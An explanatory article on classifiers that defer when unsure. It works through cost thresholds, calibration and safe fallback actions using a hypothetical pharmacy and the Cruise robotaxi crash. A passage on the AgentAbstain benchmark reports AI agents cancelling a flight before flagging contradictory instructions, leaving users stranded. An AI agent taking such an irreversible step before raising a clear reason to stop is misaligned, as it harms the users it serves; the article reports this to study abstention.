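# Classifiers That Wait When Unsure: When Deferring Lowers Expected Cost and When It Fails

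## What a deferring classifier does and why it is expected to save money or harm

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels each message as spam or not spam, and a cheque reader labels each printed mark as a digit. Developers usually train a classifier by fitting its sorting rule to past cases whose correct labels they know. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even when that label is little better than a guess. A deferring classifier can also take a safe default instead of acting on a label. Names for this approach include reject option, abstention and selective classification. Researchers hope that a little delay or extra labour will prevent many expensive or harmful mistakes.

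### A pharmacy that can hold an order

In an imaginary hospital pharmacy, whose figures here are round ones, software screens medication orders before anyone fills them. It reads the drug, the dose, and the patient's age, weight and other prescriptions, then releases orders it labels correct and cancels those it labels faulty. It can also hold an order in a queue until a pharmacist has looked at it. Holding is the wait action, the default the system takes instead of acting on a label. In other systems, the wait action might be to stop a machine, do nothing or pass the case on. Deferring on an input means choosing the wait action for it.

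The classifier gives each label a confidence score, here between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. The hospital sets a threshold, say 0.90. The system acts on the label if the score is 0.90 or above, and otherwise defers by holding the order. People who call a classifier "unsure" mean only that its score is low.

The threshold is separate from the classifier, so the hospital can change it without retraining. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model trained on the outputs of reasoning models, distinguishes this threshold from a learned "I don't know", which is an extra label that developers train the classifier to choose. An application can use both by accepting "I don't know" when the classifier chooses it and deferring on any other answer with a low score.

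Two figures describe how such a system behaves:

- coverage = inputs on which the system acts ÷ all inputs
- selective accuracy = inputs on which it acts and is right ÷ inputs on which it acts

Suppose 1,000 orders arrive in a day.

| | Orders | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.90 or more: act | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| Score below 0.90: hold | 200 | 156 | 44 |
| All orders | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |

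Coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 98%. Without the option to hold, the system would have acted on every order and been right 94% of the time. The 200 held orders include 44 of the 60 mistakes. The system would have handled the other 156 correctly, but a pharmacist now has to read those too. The 16 mistakes above the threshold are confident errors, which deferral does not catch.

Coverage and selective accuracy mean little on their own, because a system that holds every order makes no mistakes but also processes no orders. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. It may also raise selective accuracy, depending on the quality of the score.

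### The argument in steps

The usual case for deferring runs as follows.

1. Acting on a wrong label is costly. A released overdose can injure a patient, and a wrongly cancelled antibiotic leaves an infection untreated.
2. Waiting is cheap by comparison: a few minutes of a pharmacist's time and a short delay. *(Empirical assumption.)*
3. The confidence score separates hard orders from easy ones. *(Empirical assumption.)*
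4. Most wrong labels fall on the hard orders. *(Empirical assumption.)*
5. So holding the low-scoring orders removes much of the cost of errors and adds only a little cost of waiting.

Few people dispute that errors are costly, since that is why they consider deferring. Whether waiting has a low cost depends on the ward. At night, with no pharmacist on duty, delaying an insulin order can be serious. Whether the cost of waiting is low enough to justify deferring depends on the break-even error rate, which is the cost of waiting divided by the cost of an error.

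The benefit of deferring also depends on who handles the held case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the alternative to acting is often another decision-maker, who also makes errors. The best rule therefore considers that decision-maker's error rate as well as the model's uncertainty. If the pharmacist misjudges the same incomplete orders as the software, holding them helps very little.

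Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, and one can hold without the other. For example, the score might drop reliably on incomplete and contradictory orders, as it should, while the software's drug table has the wrong maximum dose for one anticoagulant. Every overdose of that drug would then go through with a high score, so the damage would come from orders that looked easy.

In the table above, the system was wrong on 22% of the orders it held and on 2% of those it acted on. The case for deferring depends on that difference. If the score had been pure noise, the 200 held orders would have contained about 12 of the 60 mistakes, and selective accuracy would have stayed at 94% even though the pharmacist had 200 extra orders to read.

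Much of the literature treats the value of deferring as settled. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists three benefits: better performance on the cases the model keeps, more trust from users, and time saved because people step in only on a few cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) calls it well established that abstention can improve a system's performance, and describes a field that now studies the mechanisms and no longer questions the value. But improvement is not guaranteed, and a hospital can't learn where its own system's mistakes fall from deferral's success elsewhere. It needs held-out data, meaning labelled cases that the developers kept back from training.

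### Ambiguous orders and unfamiliar orders

There are two quite different reasons for a classifier to be unsure about an order.

The order may be ambiguous. Suppose a doctor prescribes a dose that is right for a child of 30 kilograms and dangerous for one of 15, but leaves out the child's weight. Even a perfect judge would have to guess from that order alone. More training data would not help, because the order lacks the needed fact. Hendrickx and colleagues call deferring on such inputs ambiguity rejection. The category also includes cases where the classifier's form is too simple for the task, as when a program can only draw a straight line between two groups that a curve would separate.

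The order may also be unfamiliar, for example because the hospital has started to use a drug that came on the market after the developers trained the classifier. A pharmacist who has read the leaflet finds the order easy, but the classifier's training data has no case like it. The survey calls deferring here novelty rejection and lists several sources of such inputs. No training set contains every situation, someone may construct an input to mislead the classifier, and a sensor may break. Inputs may also drift over time, which is one form of distribution shift, a change between the inputs in training and those in use. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

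A confidence score may be low for ambiguous inputs but high for unfamiliar ones. Many such scores reflect, roughly, how far an input lies from the boundary between two labels. An order for a child's dose that omits the child's weight lies close to that boundary, so its score is low. An order for a new drug can lie anywhere, including far from the boundary on the wrong side, where the score is high. A hospital with one threshold on one score therefore has some protection against ambiguous orders and possibly none against unfamiliar ones. For this reason, novelty rejection often uses a separate filter that compares each input with the training set before classification. Staff can resolve the ambiguous order by asking the ward for the child's weight, but developers need labelled cases to deal with the new drug.

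### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways, calibration and ranking. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the label is right, so nine in ten of all orders scored 0.90 should have the right label. It ranks well if inputs that are more likely to be labeled correctly get higher scores, whatever the numerical values. Suppose three sorts of order are equally common, and the label is right 95 times in 100 on repeat prescriptions, 80 times on doses near the top of the permitted range, and 65 times on orders with a missing weight. One system scores them 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Its calibration is bad because all three scores are too high, but its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.96 holds exactly the orders with a missing weight. Another system scores all three 0.80. Its calibration is perfect, since it is right on 80% of them taken together, but it is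 useless for deferring because any threshold holds either everything or nothing. Deferral depends primarily on ranking. Ruggieri and Pugnana require that an input with a lower score carry a loss at least as large as an input with a higher one. Calibration becomes important when somebody wants to read the threshold as a probability. According to *GLiDE*, it determines whether confidence has "a stable operational meaning" among the inputs the system receives in use.

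### From cheque readers to AI agents

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published the founding paper on deferring in 1957 and a sequel, from IBM, in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, and the machine must either name the character or reject it. Chow gave each outcome a weight. A rejection weighed more than a correct reading and less than a wrong one, and some wrong readings could weigh more than others, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. In the simplest form of the resulting rule, given in the 1970 paper, the machine computes the probability of each character given the signal and rejects if the largest probability falls below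 a fixed level. A rejected character went to a second scan or to manual inspection.

Chow proved that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, but the 1957 paper acknowledged that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get. This matters for the pharmacy because if it knew the true probabilities, it would not need to ask whether the score separates hard orders from easy ones. The 1970 paper added that a rejection usually prevents less than one error on average, because the machine would have read some of the characters sent for inspection correctly. The first rejections prevent the most errors, and later ones prevent fewer as the remaining errors become rarer.

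El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between coverage and error. In contrast to Chow, they assumed that a perfect rule exists, so no input is ambiguous and the only difficulty is that the learner has too few examples to identify that rule. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training cases and acts only where those rules agree, so it never errs. If the list of candidate rules is finite, the share of inputs it must defer shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases. With infinitely many candidates, this guarantee can fail. For classifiers that draw a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which any learner that must never err has to defer on every input. They also noted that the best strategy in their setting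 is not a threshold on a confidence score, which they called the commonly used heuristic.

Most current proposals keep the threshold and send the deferred cases to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in medical diagnosis a classifier could handle the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to staff. Ruggieri and Pugnana name job screening, predictive policing and credit scoring as other fields where giving no output is better than risking a wrong one. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the scheme to AI agents inside companies, where the system either accepts the agent's result or escalates it to human review. The paper counts the outcome of that review as part of the system's reliability, so a careless reviewer lowers the whole system's score.

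AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that use tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel, editing files or running code. An agent may refuse, hand the task over or ask a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that asking differs from deferring because the agent keeps control and looks for the fact it lacks, much as the pharmacy software might message the ward for the child's weight. Timing matters more for agents than for a classifier assigning a single label, because deferring can help most before the agent has committed to anything and helps less as side effects accumulate.

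Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This fits the assumption that a system can separate hard inputs from easy ones. It only weakly supports the assumption that errors concentrate on the hard ones, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

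*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, means that it should refuse or ask. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the pattern of failure is more informative than these outdated scores. Several agents cancelled a flight and only then reported that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Where the reason to stop came up during the task, 74% of the failures happened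 after that reason had already appeared in a tool's output.

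## Pricing errors and waiting, and finding the break-even point

To find out whether holding orders lowers its expected cost, a hospital has to assign a cost to each outcome. Let L be the extra cost of acting on a wrong label, and w the extra cost of waiting, both compared with acting on a correct label. The cost w covers everything that follows from holding an order, including any mistakes the pharmacist then makes on it. L and w can be measured in money, staff time or a harm score, but both must use the same unit. The examples here use L = 100 and w = 5, so one wrong action costs as much as holding twenty orders.

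### The rule for one order

Suppose the label on an order has probability p of being wrong. Acting on it costs L with probability p and nothing extra otherwise, which averages p × L. Holding it costs w either way. So holding is cheaper exactly when

p × L > w, or p > w/L.

The ratio w/L is the break-even error rate, here 5%. An order with a 3% chance of error costs 3 on average to act on and 5 to hold, so the system should act. At 8%, acting costs 8 on average, so the system should hold. If the confidence score is the true probability that the label is right, the system should act when the score is above 1 − w/L, or 0.95.

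This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the two prices set its fixed threshold. A day's cost is the sum of the costs of its orders, so making the cheaper choice on each order minimizes the day's cost. This requires that the cost of waiting on one order not depend on what happens to the others. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes a constant wait cost, although real wait costs may vary from case to case.

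### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

The pharmacy software's two mistakes need not cost the same. Suppose releasing a faulty order costs 100, while cancelling a correct one costs only 20 because the ward soon notices and orders again. Let q be the probability that the order is faulty. On average, releasing costs 100q and cancelling costs 20(1 − q), while holding still costs 5. Releasing beats holding when q is below 5%, and cancelling beats holding when q is above 75%. Between 5% and 75%, the software should hold.

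The software can therefore be equally confident about two orders that need different treatment, and a single confidence threshold will get one of them wrong. If it is 90% sure that an order is correct, releasing the order costs 10 on average, so holding is better. If it is 90% sure that an order is faulty, cancelling costs only 2 on average, so cancelling is better.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any number of labels and any table of costs. The system finds the label with the lowest expected cost and waits if that cost exceeds w. That label is not always the most probable one. An order with a 20% chance of being faulty has an expected cost of 20 if released and 16 if cancelled, so software that could not hold orders should cancel it, even though the order is probably correct.

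### When waiting costs too much to be useful

With two labels and the same cost L for either error, a system that picks the more probable label does worst when the odds for an order are 50–50. It is then wrong half the time, at an average cost of L/2, so waiting never helps if the wait cost w is L/2 or more. For this reason, Hendrickx and colleagues require a wait cost below 0.5 when an error costs 1. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), in its review of the field, likewise describes recent work as taking a fixed wait cost between 0 and 1/2.

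If the two errors have different costs, a and b, waiting is best when q is between w/a and 1 − w/b. This range exists only if w is less than ab/(a + b), which is about 16.7 for costs of 100 and 20. The limit is higher when there are more labels. A classifier that chooses among ten digits can have up to a 90% chance of being wrong on an illegible digit, so waiting can be worth up to 0.9L.

The L/2 limit assumes that the system picks the more probable label. A faulty drug table might make the software wrong on 70% of the orders for one drug. Someone would have to discover the fault before either holding those orders or reversing the label. Holding them would save money even at a wait cost of 60, but reversing the label would save more, since the reversed label would be wrong only 30% of the time.

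### Estimated probabilities

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimates, because it assumes true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different labels.

Using several thresholds can help when the same score corresponds to different error rates for different actions. Suppose the software gives a batch of releases and a batch of cancellations the same score of 0.96, but 2% of the releases are wrong and 8% of the cancellations are. With L = 100 for both errors, the hospital should act on the releases and hold the cancellations. A single threshold can't separate the two batches because their scores are equal, but a threshold of 0.95 for releases and 0.97 for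 cancellations can.

A hospital can also group held-out orders by score and compare each group's error rate with w/L, which doesn't require a probability for each order.

### A day's orders

Suppose 1,000 orders arrive, and the score marks 900 as easy and 100 as hard. The software mislabels 9 of the easy orders (1%) and 30 of the hard ones (30%). The break-even rate of 5% lies between these two error rates.

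| Policy | Wrong actions | Orders held | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 39 | 0 | 3,900 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wait on the hard orders | 9 | 100 | 1,400 |

Waiting on the hard orders saves 2,500 compared with always acting. The saving has two parts. The hospital avoids 30 errors at 100 each, and pays for 100 waits at 5 each. In general,

saving over always acting = L × errors caught − w × cases deferred.

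Dividing by the number of deferred cases gives the average saving per case, which is L times the error rate on those cases, minus w. Deferral therefore beats always acting when the overall error rate on the deferred cases is above w/L.

A positive saving does not mean that the threshold is in the right place. Suppose the hospital holds 400 of the easy orders as well as the 100 hard ones. It catches 34 errors in 500 orders, a rate of 6.8%, which is still above break-even, and the formula gives a saving of 3,400 − 2,500 = 900. Holding only the hard orders would have saved 2,500. The saving is 1,600 lower because each easy order costs 5 to hold and only 1 on average to act on. The average error rate over all the held orders doesn't show this loss. To place the threshold, the hospital has to check the error rate among the next orders it would add to the queue and stop adding them when that rate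 falls to 5%.

The same way of counting explains a result in Chow's paper, that the error rate follows directly from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose the software holds no orders at first, and we gradually lower the error probability at which it holds one. When this threshold drops below 30%, a tenth of all orders go into the queue, each with a 0.30 chance of error, which makes 3 errors per hundred orders. When it drops below 1%, the other nine tenths follow and add 0.9 errors per hundred. The total is 3.9%, the error rate of always acting, calculated without checking any labels. But the calculation relies entirely on the software's probabilities, so an overconfident system would report too low an error rate.

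### Better accuracy at a higher cost

Developers often judge deferral by whether selective accuracy goes up. It goes up whenever the deferred cases have a higher error rate than the system's average, regardless of the prices of errors and waiting. But deferral lowers cost, compared with always acting, only if the deferred cases have an error rate above w/L.

Only one of the two conditions holds when the deferred error rate lies between the average and the break-even rate. For example, another system might also make 39 errors on 1,000 orders, an average of 3.9%, and hold 200 orders that include 9 of those errors. The error rate among the held orders would then be 4.5%.

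| | Always act | Hold 200 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 39 | 30 |
| Selective accuracy | 96.1% | 96.25% |
| Cost of errors | 3,900 | 3,000 |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | 3,900 | 4,000 |

Accuracy improves, but the hospital is 100 worse off. The score selects orders that are slightly more error-prone than average, but not enough to justify a pharmacist's time at these prices. If waiting cost 4 instead of 5, the break-even rate would be 4% and the same 200 holds would save 100.

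Other common measures also leave out the prices or assume some without stating them. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "rejection quality" that compares the error rate among deferred cases with the overall rate. For the system in the table the ratio is 4.5 to 3.9, which looks like a success. They also describe a "combined quality", the share of cases that the system either accepts and gets right or defers and would have got wrong. In the first example, with 30 errors among 100 hard orders, always acting scores 96.1% on this measure. Holding the hard orders cuts the cost from 3,900 to 1,400 but lowers the score to 92.1%, because 70 of them had the right label. The measure gives an unnecessary wait the same weight as a wrong action, so deferring a group improves the score only if more than half of its labels are wrong, a threshold few hospitals would want for a pharmacy.

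### Choosing the right comparison

Always acting is the usual baseline, but it can make a poor system look good. Suppose software would make 80 errors if it acted on all 1,000 orders, each error costs 100, and each held order costs 5. The software holds 300 orders that include 36 of the errors, a rate of 12%, and acts on 700 that include the other 44, a rate of about 6.3%. Always acting would cost 8,000. Holding the 300 costs 4,400 for errors and 1,500 for waiting, or 5,900 in total. Holding therefore saves 2,100 and raises selective accuracy, and errors are about twice as common among the held orders. But sending all 1,000 orders to the pharmacist would cost 5,000, so the hospital would save 900 by switching the software off.

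The fair comparison is with whichever is cheaper, always acting or always waiting. Both are available without any confidence score, so a score has to beat both to be worth having. The saving over always waiting has its own formula:

saving over always waiting = w × cases acted on − L × errors among them.

This is positive when the error rate among the cases acted on is below w/L. Deferring some cases therefore beats both simple policies only when the error rate is above break-even among the deferred cases and below it among the rest. In the first example, the error rate was 30% among the deferred cases and 1% among the rest, with break-even at 5%. In the last example, the rates were 12% and 6.3%, so acting on even the orders that looked safe cost more than waiting.

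This is why the concentration of errors matters. If the score is noise, orders above and below the threshold have the same error rate, which cannot be both above and below 5%. In the first example, holding 100 orders at random would catch about 4 errors and cost about 4,010, a tenth of the way from the cost of always acting to the cost of always waiting. Holding any other number at random would also cost an amount between those two. Errors that are only slightly concentrated may not be enough either, as the 12% and 6.3% show.

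### Getting the prices wrong

Only the ratio of the two prices affects the threshold, so doubling both changes no decisions. If the hospital sets L at half its true value, it makes the same decisions as if it had doubled w.

In the example with 1% and 30% groups, even a large mistake in estimating L or w does no harm, because any break-even rate between 1% and 30% leads the hospital to hold the same 100 orders. With w at 5, it could set L anywhere from 17 to just under 500 and still choose the best policy. This tolerance comes from the wide gap between the two groups' error rates, and many systems have orders with error rates spread across that gap. Suppose instead that the 39 errors are divided among four groups: 6 among 600 orders (1%), 8 among 200 (4%), 8 among 100 (8%) and 17 among 100 (17%). The true values of L and w are still 100 and 5.

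| L as the hospital believes it | Break-even rate it uses | Orders held | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 10% | 100 | 2,700 |
| 100 (correct) | 5% | 200 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 400 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Misjudging L by a factor of two adds 200 or 300 to the total cost. The orders that the hospital then wrongly holds or acts on are close to break-even, so the two choices cost nearly the same. For example, an order with a 4% chance of error costs 4 to act on and 5 to hold, so holding it by mistake adds only 1. Larger misjudgements cost much more because they also affect orders far from break-even. Setting L at a quarter of its true value removes the whole benefit of deferring. Setting it at ten times its true value sends every order to the pharmacist at a cost of 5,000, which is more than if the software had no option to hold.

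A hospital that can't decide between two values of L should average them and calculate the break-even rate from the result. If L is equally likely to be 50 or 250, the expected cost of acting on an order is p times their average, 150, so the break-even rate is 5/150, or about 3.3%. Averaging the two break-even rates, 10% and 2%, would give 6% and leave too many risky orders out of the queue.

When errors are very costly, it takes a lot of held-out data to check whether a group of orders has an error rate above or below break-even. If L is 10,000 and w is 5, the break-even error rate is 0.05% and the threshold on a true probability is 0.9995. At exactly that error rate, 2,000 orders would contain one error on average.

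### Setting a target instead of a price

Some organisations can't state w/L. Franc and colleagues point out that the costs of errors and of waiting may come in different physical units. A hospital, for example, may be unwilling to say how many minutes of a pharmacist's time equal one injured patient. It can instead cap the error rate among the orders it acts on and hold as few as possible, or fix the share of orders it must act on and make as few errors on them as possible. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes a cap on deferrals as suited to cases where the bottleneck is how fast people can process them. It credits Chow's 1957 work with the optimal rule both for such a cap and for a fixed wait cost.

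Franc and colleagues proved that both kinds of target lead to the same sort of strategy as explicit prices. The system acts when the expected cost of acting on an input is below a threshold and waits when it is above. Only the threshold differs, and the system may have to choose at random when the expected cost exactly equals it. The result also covers deciding when an existing classifier should wait, even if that classifier is not the best possible one.

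The first example, with its 900 easy orders and 100 hard ones, shows the random choice most clearly. Suppose the hospital sets a target error rate of 2% among the orders the software acts on. Acting on only the easy orders gives 1%, and acting on everything gives 3.9%. To meet the target while holding as few orders as possible, the software should act on about 32 of the hard orders, picked at random, and hold the other 68. This costs about 2,200, compared with 1,400 for holding all the hard orders. The extra cost of about 800 comes from acting on 32 orders that each cost 30 on average to act on and 5 to hold.

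A target therefore implies a cost for errors relative to waits, even when nobody states one. By acting on some hard orders and holding others, the hospital treats a 30% chance of error as exactly as bad as one wait, so an error costs only 3.3 times as much as a wait. If the pharmacist finds that ratio absurdly low, the target is too loose.

### How few deferrals can meet a target

The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a problem if it must label every input. A classifier that defers on some inputs can get below this rate on the rest. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) examines how many cases a system must defer to bring its error rate on the remaining cases down to a chosen target below the Bayes rate.

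They first proved that the lowest achievable error rate never rises as the share of deferred cases grows, and that it changes continuously. So every achievable target has a smallest share of deferrals that meets it. Any target above zero is achievable if some inputs have error probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The pharmacy example fails this condition because even its easy orders all have a 1% chance of error, so the hospital can't reach a target of 0.5% however many orders it holds.

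For exact figures they turned to a simple model. Two classes are equally common, and each case yields one measurement. In one class the measurements follow a bell curve centred at +Δ, and in the other a bell curve of the same width centred at −Δ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule picks the class whose centre is nearer and defers when the measurement falls too close to zero, the midpoint. Putting a target of 1% into their equations gives these results:

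| Δ | Error rate without deferring | Share to defer for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 81% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | none |

At Δ = 2, a few deferrals lower the error rate considerably, because a third of the deferred cases would have been errors. Ndaoud and colleagues expect deferral to help most in this middle range, where an ordinary classifier falls short of the target and a modest number of deferrals makes up the difference. But a 1% target does not minimize cost when an error costs 100 and a wait costs 5. The break-even rule would defer 10% of cases at Δ = 2 and lower the error rate to about 0.35%, at a cost of roughly 810 per 1,000 cases instead of 1,160. At Δ = 1, even deferring 81% of cases costs about 4,260 per 1,000, which is less than the 5,000 for always waiting.

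Their main theorem describes what happens as the target error rate, δ, shrinks towards zero. Without deferral, Δ has to be about √(2 log(1/δ)), where log is the natural logarithm. If the actual Δ is only a fraction c of that, with c between 1/2 and 1, deferring a share δ^((2c−1)²) of cases is enough, and this share also shrinks towards zero. This changes abruptly when c falls below 1/2, where the share that the system can act on shrinks towards zero, so it has to defer nearly everything.

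For a target of one error in a million and c = 0.75, the error rate without deferring is about 40 in a million. An exact calculation shows that deferring fewer than one case in a thousand is enough to meet the target. The theorem's formula is much looser and gives a deferral rate of about 3%. For a target of 1% with Δ = 2, it gives 63%, when 3.9% is enough. Ndaoud and colleagues checked the theorem numerically at targets of one error in ten million and one in a quadrillion, so the formula is useful for extreme targets but not for planning a pharmacist's day.

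The model also assumes two equally common classes with identically shaped bell curves a known distance apart, so the true error probability of every case can be calculated. For probabilities learned from data, Ndaoud and colleagues show that at a fixed share of deferrals the resulting rule can come close to the ideal one if the estimates are good and not too many cases lie near the threshold. When the developer fixes the error rate instead, the share of deferrals may stay above the ideal even with plenty of data.

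Their test on real data was much less encouraging than the model. They used records of 6,172 defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend. They trained a combination of four models on a quarter of the records, set the thresholds on another quarter and tested on the rest, then averaged the results over 100 random splits. They aimed for an error rate of at most 5% among defendants who reoffended and at most 5% among those who did not, counting only the cases that the system decided. The system deferred about 98% of cases and still missed both targets, with error rates of 9.6% and 12.1%. At a break-even rate of 5%, it has a higher expected cost than sending every case to a person, because it is wrong on about one in ten of the cases it decides.

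## Choosing a wait action that is safe

In the examples so far, holding an order has always cost 5. That value is right only if a pharmacist reaches the order within minutes and decides it correctly, and the patient comes to no harm in the meantime. If any of these conditions fails, w is higher, perhaps so high that the hospital would do better to act on the software's doubtful labels.

### When some orders can't wait

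Take the same 1,000 orders, with 9 errors among the 900 easy ones and 30 among the 100 hard ones. Acting on everything costs 3,900, and holding the hard orders costs 1,400. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 hard orders are urgent, such as insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is climbing, and that holding one of these costs 200. Holding any of the other 80 still costs 5. The average wait then costs

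0.20 × 200 + 0.80 × 5 = 44.

Errors on the easy orders cost 900 and waiting costs 4,400, for a day's total of 5,300, which is 1,400 more than always acting. The classifier is as good as before, with a selective accuracy of 99% and a score that still separates hard orders from easy ones. But the break-even error rate has risen from 5% to 44%, and the software is wrong on only 30% of the hard orders. Holding all the hard orders would save money only if fewer than about 13% of them were urgent.

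The hospital can lower its expected cost by calculating costs separately for urgent and non-urgent hard orders. If urgent hard orders have the same 30% error rate as the others, acting on one costs 30 on average and holding it costs 200, so the software should act. It should still hold the other 80 hard orders. The total is then 1,900, made up of 900 for the easy orders, 600 for the urgent hard orders and 400 for the held orders. If an on-call pharmacist can settle each urgent hard order at once for 15, the total falls to 1,600.

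Both improvements depend on recognizing urgent orders before choosing what to do with them. The confidence score measures only how sure the classifier is of its label, so the software has to determine urgency from other information, such as the drug, the ward or the time of the next dose.

### Five kinds of wait action

"Waiting" covers several different actions, and each is safe under different conditions.

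| Wait action | Pharmacy example | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave a new order unprocessed | The present situation stays harmless for as long as the wait lasts |
| Stop | Halt a machine that is filling a prescription | The half-finished state is harmless, and nobody needs the machine to keep going |
| Follow a simple fallback policy | Dispense the lowest standard dose | The rule is safe on the inputs that trigger it, including ones the system has misread |
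| Gather information | Ask the ward for the child's weight | Asking does no harm, and an answer can come in time and change the decision |
| Pass the case to a person | Put the order in the pharmacist's queue | The person is free in time, has the facts, and errs less often on such cases by enough to cover the cost of the wait |

Stopping is the same as doing nothing only if the system hasn't changed anything yet. Suppose a doctor switches a patient from one blood thinner to another. The software cancels the old order, gives the new one a low score and holds it, so the patient gets neither drug. If it had scored both changes before making either, the patient would have stayed on the old drug, which is usually safe for a few hours. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the agents that cancelled a flight before reporting contradictory rebooking instructions similarly left their users with no flight.

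A fallback policy is a fixed rule for cases the system can't judge. Giving the lowest standard dose is a sensible rule for most drugs, because a slightly low dose for a few hours rarely hurts anyone. But it is a bad rule for an antidote that works only at full strength, or for a patient who is allergic to the drug. A hospital that tests the rule on typical orders will learn little, because typical orders don't trigger it.

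A system can combine these actions. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recommends that an AI system in an unfamiliar situation ask a person for help and, because people may answer slowly, do nothing or follow a fallback policy while it waits. Plaut favors caution because a system can often reduce its uncertainty before a crucial decision. When the uncertainty can't be reduced, as with a coin flip, Plaut would leave the choice to the supervisor, who may decide to take the risk.

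### What waiting is worth when an answer may come

Waiting helps only if someone better placed makes the decision or a new fact arrives. If the software holds a hard order for an hour and then acts on the same label with the same facts, the expected cost rises from 30 to 35, because the wait adds 5 and the risk of error still accounts for 30.

Suppose the software has asked the ward for a missing weight. With the weight, its chance of error on the order falls from 30% to 1%, so the expected cost of acting falls from 30 to 1. The gain from waiting another hour is then

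chance of an answer × 29 − 5.

With a 60% chance of an answer in the first hour, waiting gains 12.4 on average.

If no answer comes, the software has to decide whether to wait again. An hour of silence makes it more likely that nobody has seen the message. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone on the ward is reading messages, in which case an answer comes in any given hour with 80% probability. Otherwise no answer ever comes.

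| Hour | Chance of an answer in this hour, given none so far | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17.4 | 5 | +12.4 |
| 2 | 30% | 8.7 | 5 | +3.7 |
| 3 | 9% | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

The software should therefore wait two hours at most and then act, or pass the order to someone who can phone the ward. This costs about 16 on average, compared with 30 for acting at once. If the software waits for up to 14 hours, the average cost rises to just over 30, and asking no longer has any benefit. Nearly all the waste comes from the quarter of orders that never get an answer.

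A fixed cost of 5 per hour makes waiting look safer than it is, because delaying an antibiotic does more harm in the second hour than in the first. If the second hour cost 10, the software should wait only once. Some decisions also have a deadline. If a patient needs a dose before surgery at eight, holding the order past eight has the same effect as cancelling it.

Some software scores a held order again every hour. With no new facts, the score stays the same and the software holds the order again. This can go on indefinitely, even though each decision to wait seems to do little harm. A wait action therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when time runs out.

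### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit the pedestrian, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. One-twentieth of a second later it started moving again towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

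The taxi was carrying out one of its safe defaults. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, its cars often pulled over out of traffic and sometimes stayed where they were. The software chose between the two based on which other road users were involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it appeared. In this case, it misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over.

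So the choice of fallback depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Although the manoeuvre was triggered by a detected collision rather than a low confidence score, any system that defers can have this weakness. If the pharmacy software holds an order because the patient's age looks wrong, a fallback dose based on that age is no safer than the original order.

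Such a manoeuvre aims for a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal or even small. After a collision, Koopman wants a car to stay still until it has located every nearby pedestrian with certainty, including anyone underneath it.

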